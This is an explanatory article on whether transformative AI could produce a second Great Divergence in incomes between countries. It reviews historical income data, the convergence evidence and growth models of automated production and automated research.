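# Transformative AI, Economic Growth and the Possibility of a Second Great Divergence

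## What was the Great Divergence, and what would a second one be?

The Great Divergence is the widening of income gaps between industrialising countries and the rest of the world, mainly in the nineteenth century. Britain, then north-western Europe and the countries that Europeans settled in North America and Australasia, began to grow faster than everyone else and went on doing so for generations. Much of that gap remains. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz popularised the term with his 2000 book *The Great Divergence*, and economists have since borrowed it to ask whether some countries will pull away from the others again if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work that people do now. The question reached a wider public in January 2026 through the US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

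### Size and timing

The usual figures for historical incomes come from the Maddison Project, an international group of researchers who continue the work of the economist Angus Maddison. They measure gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is a country's yearly output divided by its population, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. "Output per person" and "income per person" mean the same thing here. The estimates below are by Bolt and van Zanden, two members of the project, and are in 2011 US dollars. "Western Offshoots" is Maddison's name for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

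| Region | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Offshoots | 2,513 | 7,741 | 14,773 | 51,668 |
| Western Europe | 2,307 | 4,724 | 7,263 | 38,511 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 953 | 1,751 | 3,713 | 14,090 |
| East Asia | 1,089 | 1,086 | 1,122 | 15,698 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 929 | 994 | 1,070 | 6,991 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 800 | 850 | 1,323 | 3,491 |
| World | 1,174 | 2,212 | 3,351 | 14,700 |

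In 1820 the Western Offshoots had about three times the income of Sub-Saharan Africa. The ratio rose to 11 to 1 by 1950 and about 22 to 1 by 2000, then fell to 15 to 1 by 2016. East Asia's income fell from less than half that of the Offshoots to a thirteenth, but then recovered to almost a third. Nievas and Piketty (2025), in *WID National Accounts Series*, find similar timing, with regional gaps widening from 1800 to 1914 and most of Asia beginning to catch up in the 1950s.

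Modest growth was enough to produce the Great Divergence. British income per person rose from $3,306 in 1820 to $7,594 in 1900, or about 1 per cent a year. East Asian income per person did not rise at all over the same period, so the gap between the two more than doubled.

Single countries can show a starker contrast. Britain's income per person was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports work on growth in poor countries. The modern ratio is solid enough, but the 1800 ratio is closer to an informed guess. Sub-Saharan Africa had no official statistics that fully covered GDP before 1950, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, and Bolt and van Zanden themselves call the early African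 estimates highly speculative.

Historians disagree about when the divergence began. Pomeranz argued in 2000 that the richest parts of China, especially the Yangzi delta, kept level with the richest parts of Europe until the early nineteenth century. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, puts the break at around 1700. They disagreed partly about what to compare. China had 160 million people in 1600 and Great Britain 4.2 million, so an average for all of China hides differences between regions as large as European countries. Broadberry compared Europe's leading economy with an estimate for China's leading region and found no significant gap until after 1700. The estimate assumes that the leading region was always about 75 per cent ahead of the rest of China, as the Yangzi delta was in the 1820s. Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date. Whichever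 date is right, regional incomes already differed a good deal when industrialisation spread. The claim in the United Nations Development Programme article *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) that the world of 1800 had "almost no income gap" between regions therefore does not fit the Maddison figures.

Broadberry also finds that north-western Europe pulled ahead more by shrinking less often and less severely in bad periods than by growing faster in good ones, a finding that matters for poor countries today. Italy, Spain and China all had long spells of growth before 1800, but then lost the gains.

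### Why Europe, and why then

Pomeranz attributed the divergence to coal and colonies. He argued that both ends of Eurasia were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre, and that Britain escaped because it had accessible coal and because the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), starts from prices instead. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour and burned coal paid for itself in Lancashire but would have lost money in France or India. Critics dispute the wage figures, especially for the women and children who spun yarn by hand.

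Joel Mokyr gives most weight to useful knowledge. In his account, eighteenth-century Britain and its neighbours had a culture in which scientists and craftsmen published and exchanged what they knew, so that one invention led to the next. High wages may make an employer want a machine, but somebody has to know how to build it. The institutional account, associated with Douglass North and with Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, holds that secure property and limits on rulers made it worthwhile to invest and invent. It also holds that colonial powers left many of today's poor countries with institutions that neither secured property nor limited rulers.

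These explanations are partly compatible, and few historians hold to only one. They have different implications for latecomers. Knowledge spreads fairly easily, but coalfields cannot be moved and institutions change slowly. On Allen's account, a low-wage country adopts a labour-saving machine only when the machine becomes cheaper or wages there rise, however well local engineers understand it.

### Catching up since the 1990s

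"Unconditional convergence" means that poor countries grow faster on average than rich ones, whatever their policies, schooling or institutions. Tests in the 1990s found little sign of it. Using more recent data, *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that poorer countries had been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found a trend towards convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000. Kremer and colleagues attribute the change to slower growth in rich countries as well as faster growth in poor ones, while Patel and colleagues think faster growth in poor countries was the main cause.

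A count by the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, supports this. Of the 43 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65 per cent then grew faster than the high-income average. Part of the reason is that economies shrank less often, as Broadberry found for early modern Europe. In the 1980s, 42 per cent of low-income countries had negative average growth, against 16 per cent in the 2000s and 2010s, according to an article that the Center reproduces.

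The same article puts the speed of convergence between 2005 and 2015 at 0.7 per cent a year. If two countries converged at exactly this average rate, a gap of 25 to 1 between them would take about a century to narrow to 5 to 1.

It is also unclear how robust the finding is. Acemoglu and Carlos Molina argued in *Converging to Converge?*, a reply to Kremer and colleagues, that the result depends on leaving out country fixed effects, which are statistical terms that account for each country's permanent advantages and handicaps. Their objection is more about why incomes converged and whether they will keep converging than about whether the gaps shrank. More troubling, World Bank data show that the spread of incomes across 204 countries, which fell in the 2000s, levelled off from the mid-2010s. Between 2019 and 2022, poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones, according to a column on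 Today in the Markets. Patel and colleagues returned to the subject in January 2026 with an essay titled *We Were Wrong About Convergence*.

Individual countries still differ widely in how fast they catch up. China's income per person rose from 29.2 to 33.5 per cent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, according to a column on interest.co.nz, while India's progress was much slower. AI is therefore arriving at a time when poorer countries can catch up with richer ones, but don't do so automatically.

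### The economics in brief

Much confusion about divergence comes from mixing up levels and growth rates. If incomes of $50,000 in one country and $10,000 in another both grow at 2 per cent a year, both double in about 35 years. The difference in dollars also doubles, but the ratio stays at 5 to 1. Economists usually mean the ratio when they speak of a gap, and the ratio changes only when growth rates differ.

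A frontier economy is one that uses the most productive technology available, as Britain did in 1850 and the United States does today. A growth regime is a long period in which output per person grows at a characteristic rate. In the present regime, output per person at the frontier grows about 2 per cent a year. American income per person grew 1.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 2016.

To explain such rates, economists write output as a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory that they revised in 2025, begin with

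Y = F(AK, BL)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. A and B measure how productive technology makes each unit of capital and labour, respectively. In a bakery, K is the ovens, L is the bakers and Y is the bread. Doubling both the ovens and the bakers doubles the bread, which economists call constant returns to scale.

Three more terms describe how such an economy behaves.

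- Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If the same bakers with the same ovens find a better way of working and bake 5 per cent more bread, TFP has risen by 5 per cent.
- The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If the bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and fuel, and $65,000 of it goes on wages, the labour share is 65 per cent. The remainder is the capital share, which in this simple division includes land rents and profits.
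- The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker. The elasticity is then about 0.5.

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the two are gross complements. Extra ovens without extra bakers soon add little bread, and as ovens accumulate, a growing share of income goes to the scarce bakers. When the elasticity is above one, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and accumulating machines raises the share of income that goes to their owners. Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity today to be no greater than one.

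In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out two regularities of industrial economies that growth theorists have tried to explain ever since. The first is that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run. American income per person, for example, has doubled about every 35 to 40 years since 1950. The second is that labour's share of income stays roughly constant, at about two-thirds, although each worker now has far more machinery than in Kaldor's day.

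The usual explanation of these two Kaldor facts is that labour is the bottleneck. People save part of output and turn it into capital, so capital grows along with output, but the number of workers does not. The most profitable inventions are therefore those that raise B, letting one worker do what used to take two. If B rises by 2 per cent a year while A, the workforce and the saving rate stay the same, then effective labour, capital and output all settle at 2 per cent growth. Because effective labour and capital grow at the same rate, their shares of income stay constant.

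That explanation depends on labour being hard to replace. Transformative AI is AI that can do enough human work to change the long-run growth rate or the division of income between labour and capital, and so break at least one of the Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek use the term more narrowly, for AI that makes capital such a close substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. They find that under almost any standard assumptions, such AI greatly speeds up growth and lowers the labour share.

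Economic growth has sped up before. World income per person took about eighty years to almost double after 1820, then about sixty years to double again, and then about forty. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) dates the start of the acceleration to 1820, with only pockets of growth before then. Steady growth of 2 per cent describes at most the last two centuries, so it is a weak guide to the effects of a very different technology.

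### Three meanings of a second divergence

Suppose two countries are alike except that one puts each new technology to productive use ten years after the other, a delay called its adoption lag. The follower's income today is what the leader's was ten years ago, so the percentage gap between them equals the leader's growth over the past decade. At 2 per cent a year, the leader is 22 per cent richer. If AI then raised the leader's growth to 10 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the effect on the gap would depend on what happened afterwards.

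The gap in levels may be temporary. If the boost lasts twenty years and the leader's growth then drops back to 2 per cent, the ratio climbs from 1.22 to 2.6, stays there for a while, and returns to 1.22 as the follower goes through the same boom ten years late. Coefficient Giving calls this future "the fade". The gap could also close without the leader slowing down, if followers grew faster than the leader once the new technology reached them.

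A second Great Divergence may be a permanent gap in income levels. If 10 per cent growth continues in both countries, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's rises to 2.6 and stays there. The follower is richer than it ever was, but it never regains its old position relative to the leader.

Growth rates may instead differ permanently. If the follower never fully adopts the technology and stays at 2 per cent growth while the leader grows at 10, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's doubles about every nine years, without limit. The ratio can also grow without limit if the follower adopts everything ten years late, provided the leader's growth rate keeps rising.

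The first Great Divergence does not fit neatly under any of these. For East Asia it now looks like a temporary gap, though it took well over a century to open and begin to close. The gap between Sub-Saharan Africa and the richest countries has narrowed since 2000, but in 2016 it was still wider than in 1950. A new gap that outlasted a working life would deserve the comparison with the nineteenth century even if it eventually closed, but a gap of a few years hardly would.

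On all three meanings, the thesis requires AI to raise growth at the frontier and other countries to follow slowly or incompletely. Coefficient Giving's argument rests on both assumptions, and either could fail without the other. If frontier growth doesn't speed up, a ten-year lag in adopting AI would set a country back no more than a ten-year lag in anything else does now. Even an enormous acceleration would leave relative incomes unchanged if other countries adopted AI without a lag. The first assumption is mostly a matter of growth theory, and depends on how far capital can replace labour in production and research. The second concerns wages, electricity, finance and institutions in countries that build little of the technology themselves.

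## How could automating production speed up growth?

Labour limits growth today because an economy can use its savings to add machines but not workers. The case for much faster growth starts from the possibility that machines will be able to operate without workers.

### Why more machines are not enough

Take an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5. One simple production function with that property is

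Y = 1 / (1/AK + 1/BL)

Suppose effective capital AK and effective labour BL both start at 100, so that output is 50. Doubling AK raises output to 67, doubling it again gives 80, and ten times the original AK gives 91. Output never reaches 100, however many machines people build, because effective labour is still 100. Better machines do not help much either, since raising A has the same effect as raising K. Trammell and Korinek, in a longer 2023 version of their survey for readers outside economics, show that this holds whenever the elasticity is below one. As capital grows, output per person approaches B and stops growing.

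They also give a rule for long-run growth. If B grows at a steady rate g_B while A and the workforce stay fixed, growth settles at the smaller of sA and g_B, where s is the share of output that people save and turn into capital. sA is how fast capital would grow if workers were never scarce. In the present growth regime g_B is smaller, at about 2 per cent a year, so extra saving makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

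### When machines can replace workers

Now suppose that a machine can do anything a worker can. Output is then a simple sum:

Y = AK + BL

Each year people save a share s of output Y and turn it into machines. Each unit of new capital adds A to output without needing a worker to operate it, so output rises by A times sY. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of sA.

If a machine produces half its own value in a year (A = 0.5) and people save a fifth of output, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles about every seven years, with no new inventions or extra workers. If 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, growth falls to 5 per cent.

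Growth is fast but steady if A is fixed, and accelerates if A rises. Suppose A improves by 2 per cent a year. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines grows by 10 per cent in the first year, and its annual growth rate reaches 12 per cent after ten years, 15 per cent after twenty and 27 per cent after fifty. This growth is explosive in the sense that its rate keeps rising, though output remains finite at every date. Inventors would also have good reason to keep raising A. Today they gain mostly by making scarce labour more productive, but Trammell and Korinek point out that improving the machines usually pays better once labour no longer limits output.

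None of this requires machines to replace workers perfectly. If the elasticity of substitution rises above one and stays there, growth settles at the larger of sA and g_B instead of the smaller. Machines also don't have to be good at everything. If they can build more machines without human help, capital can grow quickly even while restaurants and nurseries still need people. In one special case that Trammell and Korinek work through, capital has a constant share α of income in making consumer goods, and consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. With α at one-third and capital growing at 10 per cent, consumption would grow at a little over 3 per cent.

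People might save less as they get richer, and saving also depends on who receives the income, since people who live on wages currently save less than people who live on capital. But Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating while A keeps rising, unless people become almost completely unwilling to postpone consumption as they grow richer.

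### Automating one task at a time

Firms replace workers gradually, automating weaving, then bookkeeping, then perhaps driving. Joseph Zeira modeled this process in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model in 2018. To study long-run growth, economists most often use the version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019).

In their model, production requires a large number of tasks, all of them necessary and none easy to substitute for another. Machines or people can do a share b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. When machines are plentiful, firms spread them evenly over the first group and put all their workers on the second. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output is

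Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

In an example with 900 machines and 100 workers, output is 360 when half of the tasks are automated. Doubling the number of machines raises output only to 379, because the workers are the bottleneck. If the number of machines instead stays at 900 and half of the tasks that people still do are automated, the automated share b rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and output rises to 800.

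This formula is the same as the first one above if A = 1/b² and B = 1/(1 − b)². Automation therefore lowers A, from 4 to 1.8 in the example, and raises B, from 4 to 16. Surprisingly, this means that partial automation works like an improvement in labour rather than capital. The machines have to cover more tasks, so there are fewer of them on each, while the same 100 workers have half as many tasks and can do twice as much of each.

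This helps explain why two centuries of automation have not produced explosive growth. If firms automate 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, B grows by about 2 per cent a year in this example, as in the familiar growth regime. In the 2017 draft of their chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones accordingly treat AI as the latest form of a process that also includes electricity and the combustion engine.

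The pattern changes when machines can do every task, and it can change sooner. In the example, suppose machines become able to do more than 90 per cent of the tasks while there are still only 900 machines. Firms then have too few machines for all the work machines could do, so they keep some people on that work. An extra machine and an extra worker are now interchangeable, as in Y = AK + BL. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 that if automation stays ahead of the supply of machines in this way, the economy grows as it would under full replacement. If automation stalls with a few tasks left, however, machines eventually become plentiful again and the remaining tasks hold output back as weak links.

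Acemoglu and Restrepo add that technical progress also creates new tasks, such as web development, and that people have so far been the first to do them. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine that had all of them could do the new tasks too. Their argument seems logically sound, but it doesn't help predict when full automation would happen. Because new tasks can appear, a count of today's tasks could badly underestimate how much work remains to automate.

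### Expensive robots and rising wages

Full automation can happen even if robots stay expensive. Suppose a robot can do any job but costs $2 million. Firms won't buy it while workers are much cheaper. But as the economy grows, wages rise, while the return on an extra dollar of ordinary equipment stays about the same. Eventually, firms earn a higher return by spending that dollar on robots.

In Trammell and Korinek's version, which builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, firms start to build robots when equipment per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the price of a robot, where α is equipment's share of income. If that share is one-third, the multiplier is a half, so firms start to build $2 million robots once each worker has $1 million of equipment. If equipment per worker starts at $250,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year, it reaches that level in about 70 years. Halving the price of the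 robot would bring the date forward by 35 years.

This extends Robert Allen's explanation of the Lancashire cotton machines from spinning to all work. It depends on one demanding premise, that a machine able to do every job is possible at some finite price. If the premise is right, rapid growth is likely eventually, whatever this decade's growth figures are. But it could take a very long time, and most of the current interest comes from the chance that the price of machine labour will collapse sooner.

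### Land and natural resources

The main physical objection is that machines need ore, energy and somewhere to stand, and nobody can manufacture more of the Earth. Economists usually call all of this "land". To see how much it matters, write output as

Y = A × (reproducible inputs)^a × (land)^(1 − a)

A now stands for technology in general, not only the productivity of capital. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can make more of. Before automation, capital is the only such input, and its share is about 33 per cent. Once machines can replace workers, a also includes labour's share, so it covers everything except land.

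A 1 per cent rise in reproducible inputs raises output by a per cent, so output grows at g_Y = g_A + a × (growth of capital). If people save a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. Substituting gives g_Y = g_A + a·g_Y, and therefore

g_Y = g_A / (1 − a)

With technical progress of 1 per cent a year, growth is about 1.5 per cent when a is 33 per cent and 20 per cent when a is 95 per cent. The difference comes from reinvestment. Each 1 per cent of extra output funds more machines, which produce a further 0.33 per cent in the first case and 0.95 per cent in the second, and that output funds more machines in turn.

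In this model, land stops growth from accelerating but still allows it to be high. The growth rate is sensitive to land's share, however, even though that share is small. Growth would be 10 per cent if land's share were 10 per cent, but only 5 per cent if it were 20 per cent.

The model also assumes that land's share of income stays constant however scarce land becomes relative to machines. If land and machines are gross complements, land's share climbs towards 100 per cent and growth ends up depending on how quickly people learn to use resources more sparingly. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use kept pace with output, 20 per cent annual growth would use up that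 margin in under fifty years, and yearly doubling would do so in a little over twelve. Energy is therefore no reason to rule out a few decades of very fast growth, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate such growth for a century.

The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which may be very different from the rate in the first decades. Saving limits how fast capital can grow. If the capital stock is worth three years of output and people save a fifth of output, capital grows by less than 7 per cent a year. For it to grow by 20 per cent a year at the same saving rate, each unit of capital would have to produce three times as much, which would take more than a century with technical progress of 1 per cent a year. Growth could accelerate much sooner only if people saved more or machines earned back their cost much faster than today's capital does.

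### Hanson's estimate

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) is an early attempt to estimate how such machines would affect growth. In its model, human labour has a 25 per cent share of the inputs to production, computers have 2 per cent, and other capital, including education, has 50 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent acts like land. The population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. While computers are too expensive to replace workers, world output in the model grows by 4.3 per cent a year.

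When computers become cheap enough to replace workers, labour's 25 per cent joins the 2 per cent whose price is collapsing. Halving every two years is a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year, and growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 35) / 0.23 ≈ 45 per cent a year

World output then doubles every 18 months. If a fifth of labour's original share stays with jobs that only people can do, it doubles every 27 months.

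Hanson called these values conservative, and his land-like share is much larger than 5 per cent. But most of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stayed constant, the same equation would give growth of only 4.3 per cent after full automation. Growth reaches 45 per cent only if the cost of replacing a bricklayer keeps halving every two years, as the cost of a calculation did. Hanson also assumed that new machines are available instantly and never wear out. He mentioned an earlier extrapolation of world growth, which had large uncertainties and suggested that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, but this did not happen.

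### How fast can machines build machines?

Whether robots, factories and power plants could multiply at such rates is partly an engineering question. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed recent answer. Damon Binder, of Coefficient Giving, sets out the calculations in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from input-output tables, in which US government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. He replaces the workers in about 400 industries with robots and computers, leaves every production method as it was in 2017, and works out the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made. In effect, he measures sA from industrial data, with s set to one and wear deducted.

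The table gives the time that output takes to double, in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers have a realistic cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Deliveries and construction take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
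| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot, whose parts are much like a car's, costs $30,000. If it worked day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row for plants run as they are now would rise only from 1.2 years to 2.1.

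These rates involve no technical progress, and under the land formula growth without technical progress eventually stops. But the limit arrives slowly, and Binder is describing the long period before land matters much. With a land share of 5 per cent, ten times as many machines means only 11 per cent less output per machine, and a thousand times as many means about 29 per cent less.

Today's economy could not start at these speeds because it produces the wrong mix of goods. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output and would be 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to make this transition without letting anyone's consumption fall. He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. If people reinvest half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy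 production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. For comparison, Binder cites a 2025 study of component supplies by the research group Epoch AI, which found that producing 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year was plausible by 2030 if demand surged.

Power is the tightest physical constraint. Building enough factories and equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. The fourth part of the series estimates that a solar-powered electricity industry would need 1.6 years to produce its own replacement, against about a month for the present mix of power plants. In a version of the model that leaves out some equipment needed only for human workers, switching to solar lengthens the fastest possible doubling time from about 7 months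 to about 17. Binder thinks that much lighter panels, built to last a single year, could eventually cut the limit set by energy to a few weeks. That estimate depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, so it deserves much less weight than the figures from existing industry. The third part's doubling time of four to eight months also deserves much less weight, because it assumes that producers adapt their methods to robots and borrow the best techniques from any period since 1947. Industry has at least used those methods in practice.

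Broad industry tables can hide a narrow bottleneck. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the most advanced computer chips might be one, since their supply chain is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, so extra spending could make up for long delays, but he conceded that he had not looked into it closely. Another reader asked who would buy all the output. A rich population might well prefer leisure and human company to a second house, which would slow growth. Rivalry between countries or firms could still keep investment high.

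Binder's figures are also for physical output, and he doesn't try to convert them into GDP. If machines produce vast quantities of steel and robots, the prices of both will collapse, and doubling the tonnage will much less than double its value. A doubling time of one year therefore can't be compared directly with the 2 per cent growth of the present regime.

The figures are best read as an upper limit on how fast an economy could grow once it has automated all of its production. They make it hard to argue that factories and mines alone would limit such an economy's growth to a few per cent a year. They don't show whether AI can automate all production, and Binder himself says current systems are not close to doing so.

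If machines began to build machines without people, the change should appear in national accounts. A growing share of each dollar spent on electronics should go to the owners of capital, counting every supplier back to the mine, and that share would reach 100 per cent once production needed no human labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) measures this share, which was flat or falling slightly in July 2026.

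## Could automating research make growth explode?

The models of automated production take technical progress as given, but it comes from research, which AI might also do. The extra output from better technology could then fund more research, which would improve technology again, and growth could speed up even while production still needed workers. How much it speeds up depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

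### Ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth model of 1995:

g_A = c × L^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, g_A is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If λ is 1 and β is 3, then each time technology doubles, eight times as many researchers are needed to maintain the same growth rate.

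Growth is steady only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L

where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Steady growth therefore needs ever more of them.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, estimated λ/β by comparing growth in research effort with growth in what the research achieved. Doubling the density of a computer chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the estimate of λ/β was about one-third. At that value, if the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, in line with population, technology grows by only a third of 1 per cent a year. Actual growth has been faster because the share of people working in research has risen, which cannot continue indefinitely.

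If machines could do all research but production still needed people, the supply of research machines would grow with output, and so with both technology and population. If the population grows by 1 per cent, the extra research eventually raises technology by a third of 1 per cent. The higher output provides a third of 1 per cent more research machines, which raise technology by a further ninth of 1 per cent, and so on. The total rise in technology is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of 1 per cent. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that automating research alone would raise long-run growth only from one-third to one-half of population growth. With a constant population, the growth rate would still fall towards zero.

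The series has a finite total because each step is smaller than the one before. If λ/β were above one, each step would be larger, and growth would be explosive. Automated research might well have a higher ratio than human research. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argued in 2024 that the average ability of researchers has declined as more people have gone into research. Allowing for this decline raises λ/β to about three-fifths. A lab that runs copies of its best model would avoid the decline. But even at three-fifths, growth would not be explosive, because automation would raise it only from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth.

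There could be a large boom before growth settles at these long-run rates. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of the Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. If total research effort grew at that pace, technology would eventually double every 30 months, even with a ratio of one-third. The boom would fade once the supply of chips stopped growing so fast. But spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 per cent of American GDP, so it could expand for a long time first. Automated researchers might also use that time to develop machines that can do all production work, which would make the faster growth permanent.

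### Feedback between software, chips and output

The economy-wide λ/β of one-third is an average across very different fields. In semiconductors, the research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which suggests a λ/β of about 5. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the economy as a network of sectors whose discoveries help one another.

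The amount of work that AI can do depends on three things: how good the software is, how much computing a dollar's worth of chips provides, and how many dollars people spend on chips. Multiplied together, these give "effective compute". Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- f_Y is the share of human tasks in producing goods and services that AI has taken over.
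- f_S, f_H and f_A are the corresponding shares in software research, hardware research and all other research.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how fast ideas get harder to find in those three kinds of research, with λ set to one.
- α is capital's share of income.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Research effort in software rises by f_S per cent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S per cent better. Hardware works in the same way. General research raises technology by f_A/β_A per cent, and the extra capital that accumulates as a result multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1 − α). AI's direct work in production adds f_Y per cent to output. Better software and chips raise effective compute directly, and higher output raises it by funding more chips. If these effects together raise effective compute by more than the original 1 per cent, each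 round of increases is larger than the last.

With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and α at about one-third, the four kinds of automation have very different weights.

| What AI automates | Weight in the condition | Contribution if AI does 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1/1 = 1 | 0.05 |
| Hardware research | 1/0.2 = 5 | 0.25 |
| All other research | 1/(0.67 × 3.1) ≈ 0.48 | 0.02 |

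The weights add up to about 7.5, so growth becomes explosive when AI does more than 13 per cent (1/7.5) of the tasks in every sector. The threshold rises to 17 per cent (1/6) if AI automates tasks only in software and hardware research, and to 20 per cent (1/5) if it does so only in hardware research. Fully automating general research alone contributes 0.48, less than the 1 needed, which is why the economy-wide estimate gives no explosion.

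Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere. The left-hand side of the condition is then about 1.32, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. At a singularity, output becomes infinite, so the model stops applying.

The simulation assumes that automation happens and does not predict when. It also assumes that the relationship between research effort and software progress stays the same, however good the software already is. The basic condition assumes that AI's growing output in some tasks can make up for slower progress in others, but the authors find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

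The thresholds are low mainly because of the figure for chips, β_H. Trammell and Korinek note that this figure is valid only if chip research has not benefited from advances in other industries, which seems unlikely for a field that depends on optics, chemistry and precision machinery. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 29 per cent, and the one for software and hardware research from 17 to 50 per cent. Passing a threshold also means only that the growth rate has begun to rise, and at a sum of 1.01 the rise could be too slow for anyone to notice.

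### How quickly does software improve?

In the six-year simulation, software research supplies 1 of the 1.32, so the result depends heavily on β_S. Researchers usually estimate 1/β_S by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who found that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than software efficiency, which would put β_S just below one.

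Both growth rates are hard to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much the efficiency of AI algorithms improves each year. Three of the estimates are 3, 3.5 and 10 times, and a fourth is 2.5 times for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. As for inputs, staff numbers at leading labs grew two- or threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

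If research effort triples every year, efficiency gains of 10 times a year imply that 1/β_S is about 2.1, gains of 3 times imply exactly 1, and gains of 1.5 times imply 0.37. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value above which a software loop explodes by itself and below which it fizzles out. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, growth can explode at a lower value because chips and output also contribute. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, 1/β_S has to exceed only 0.68, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 2.1 times a year.

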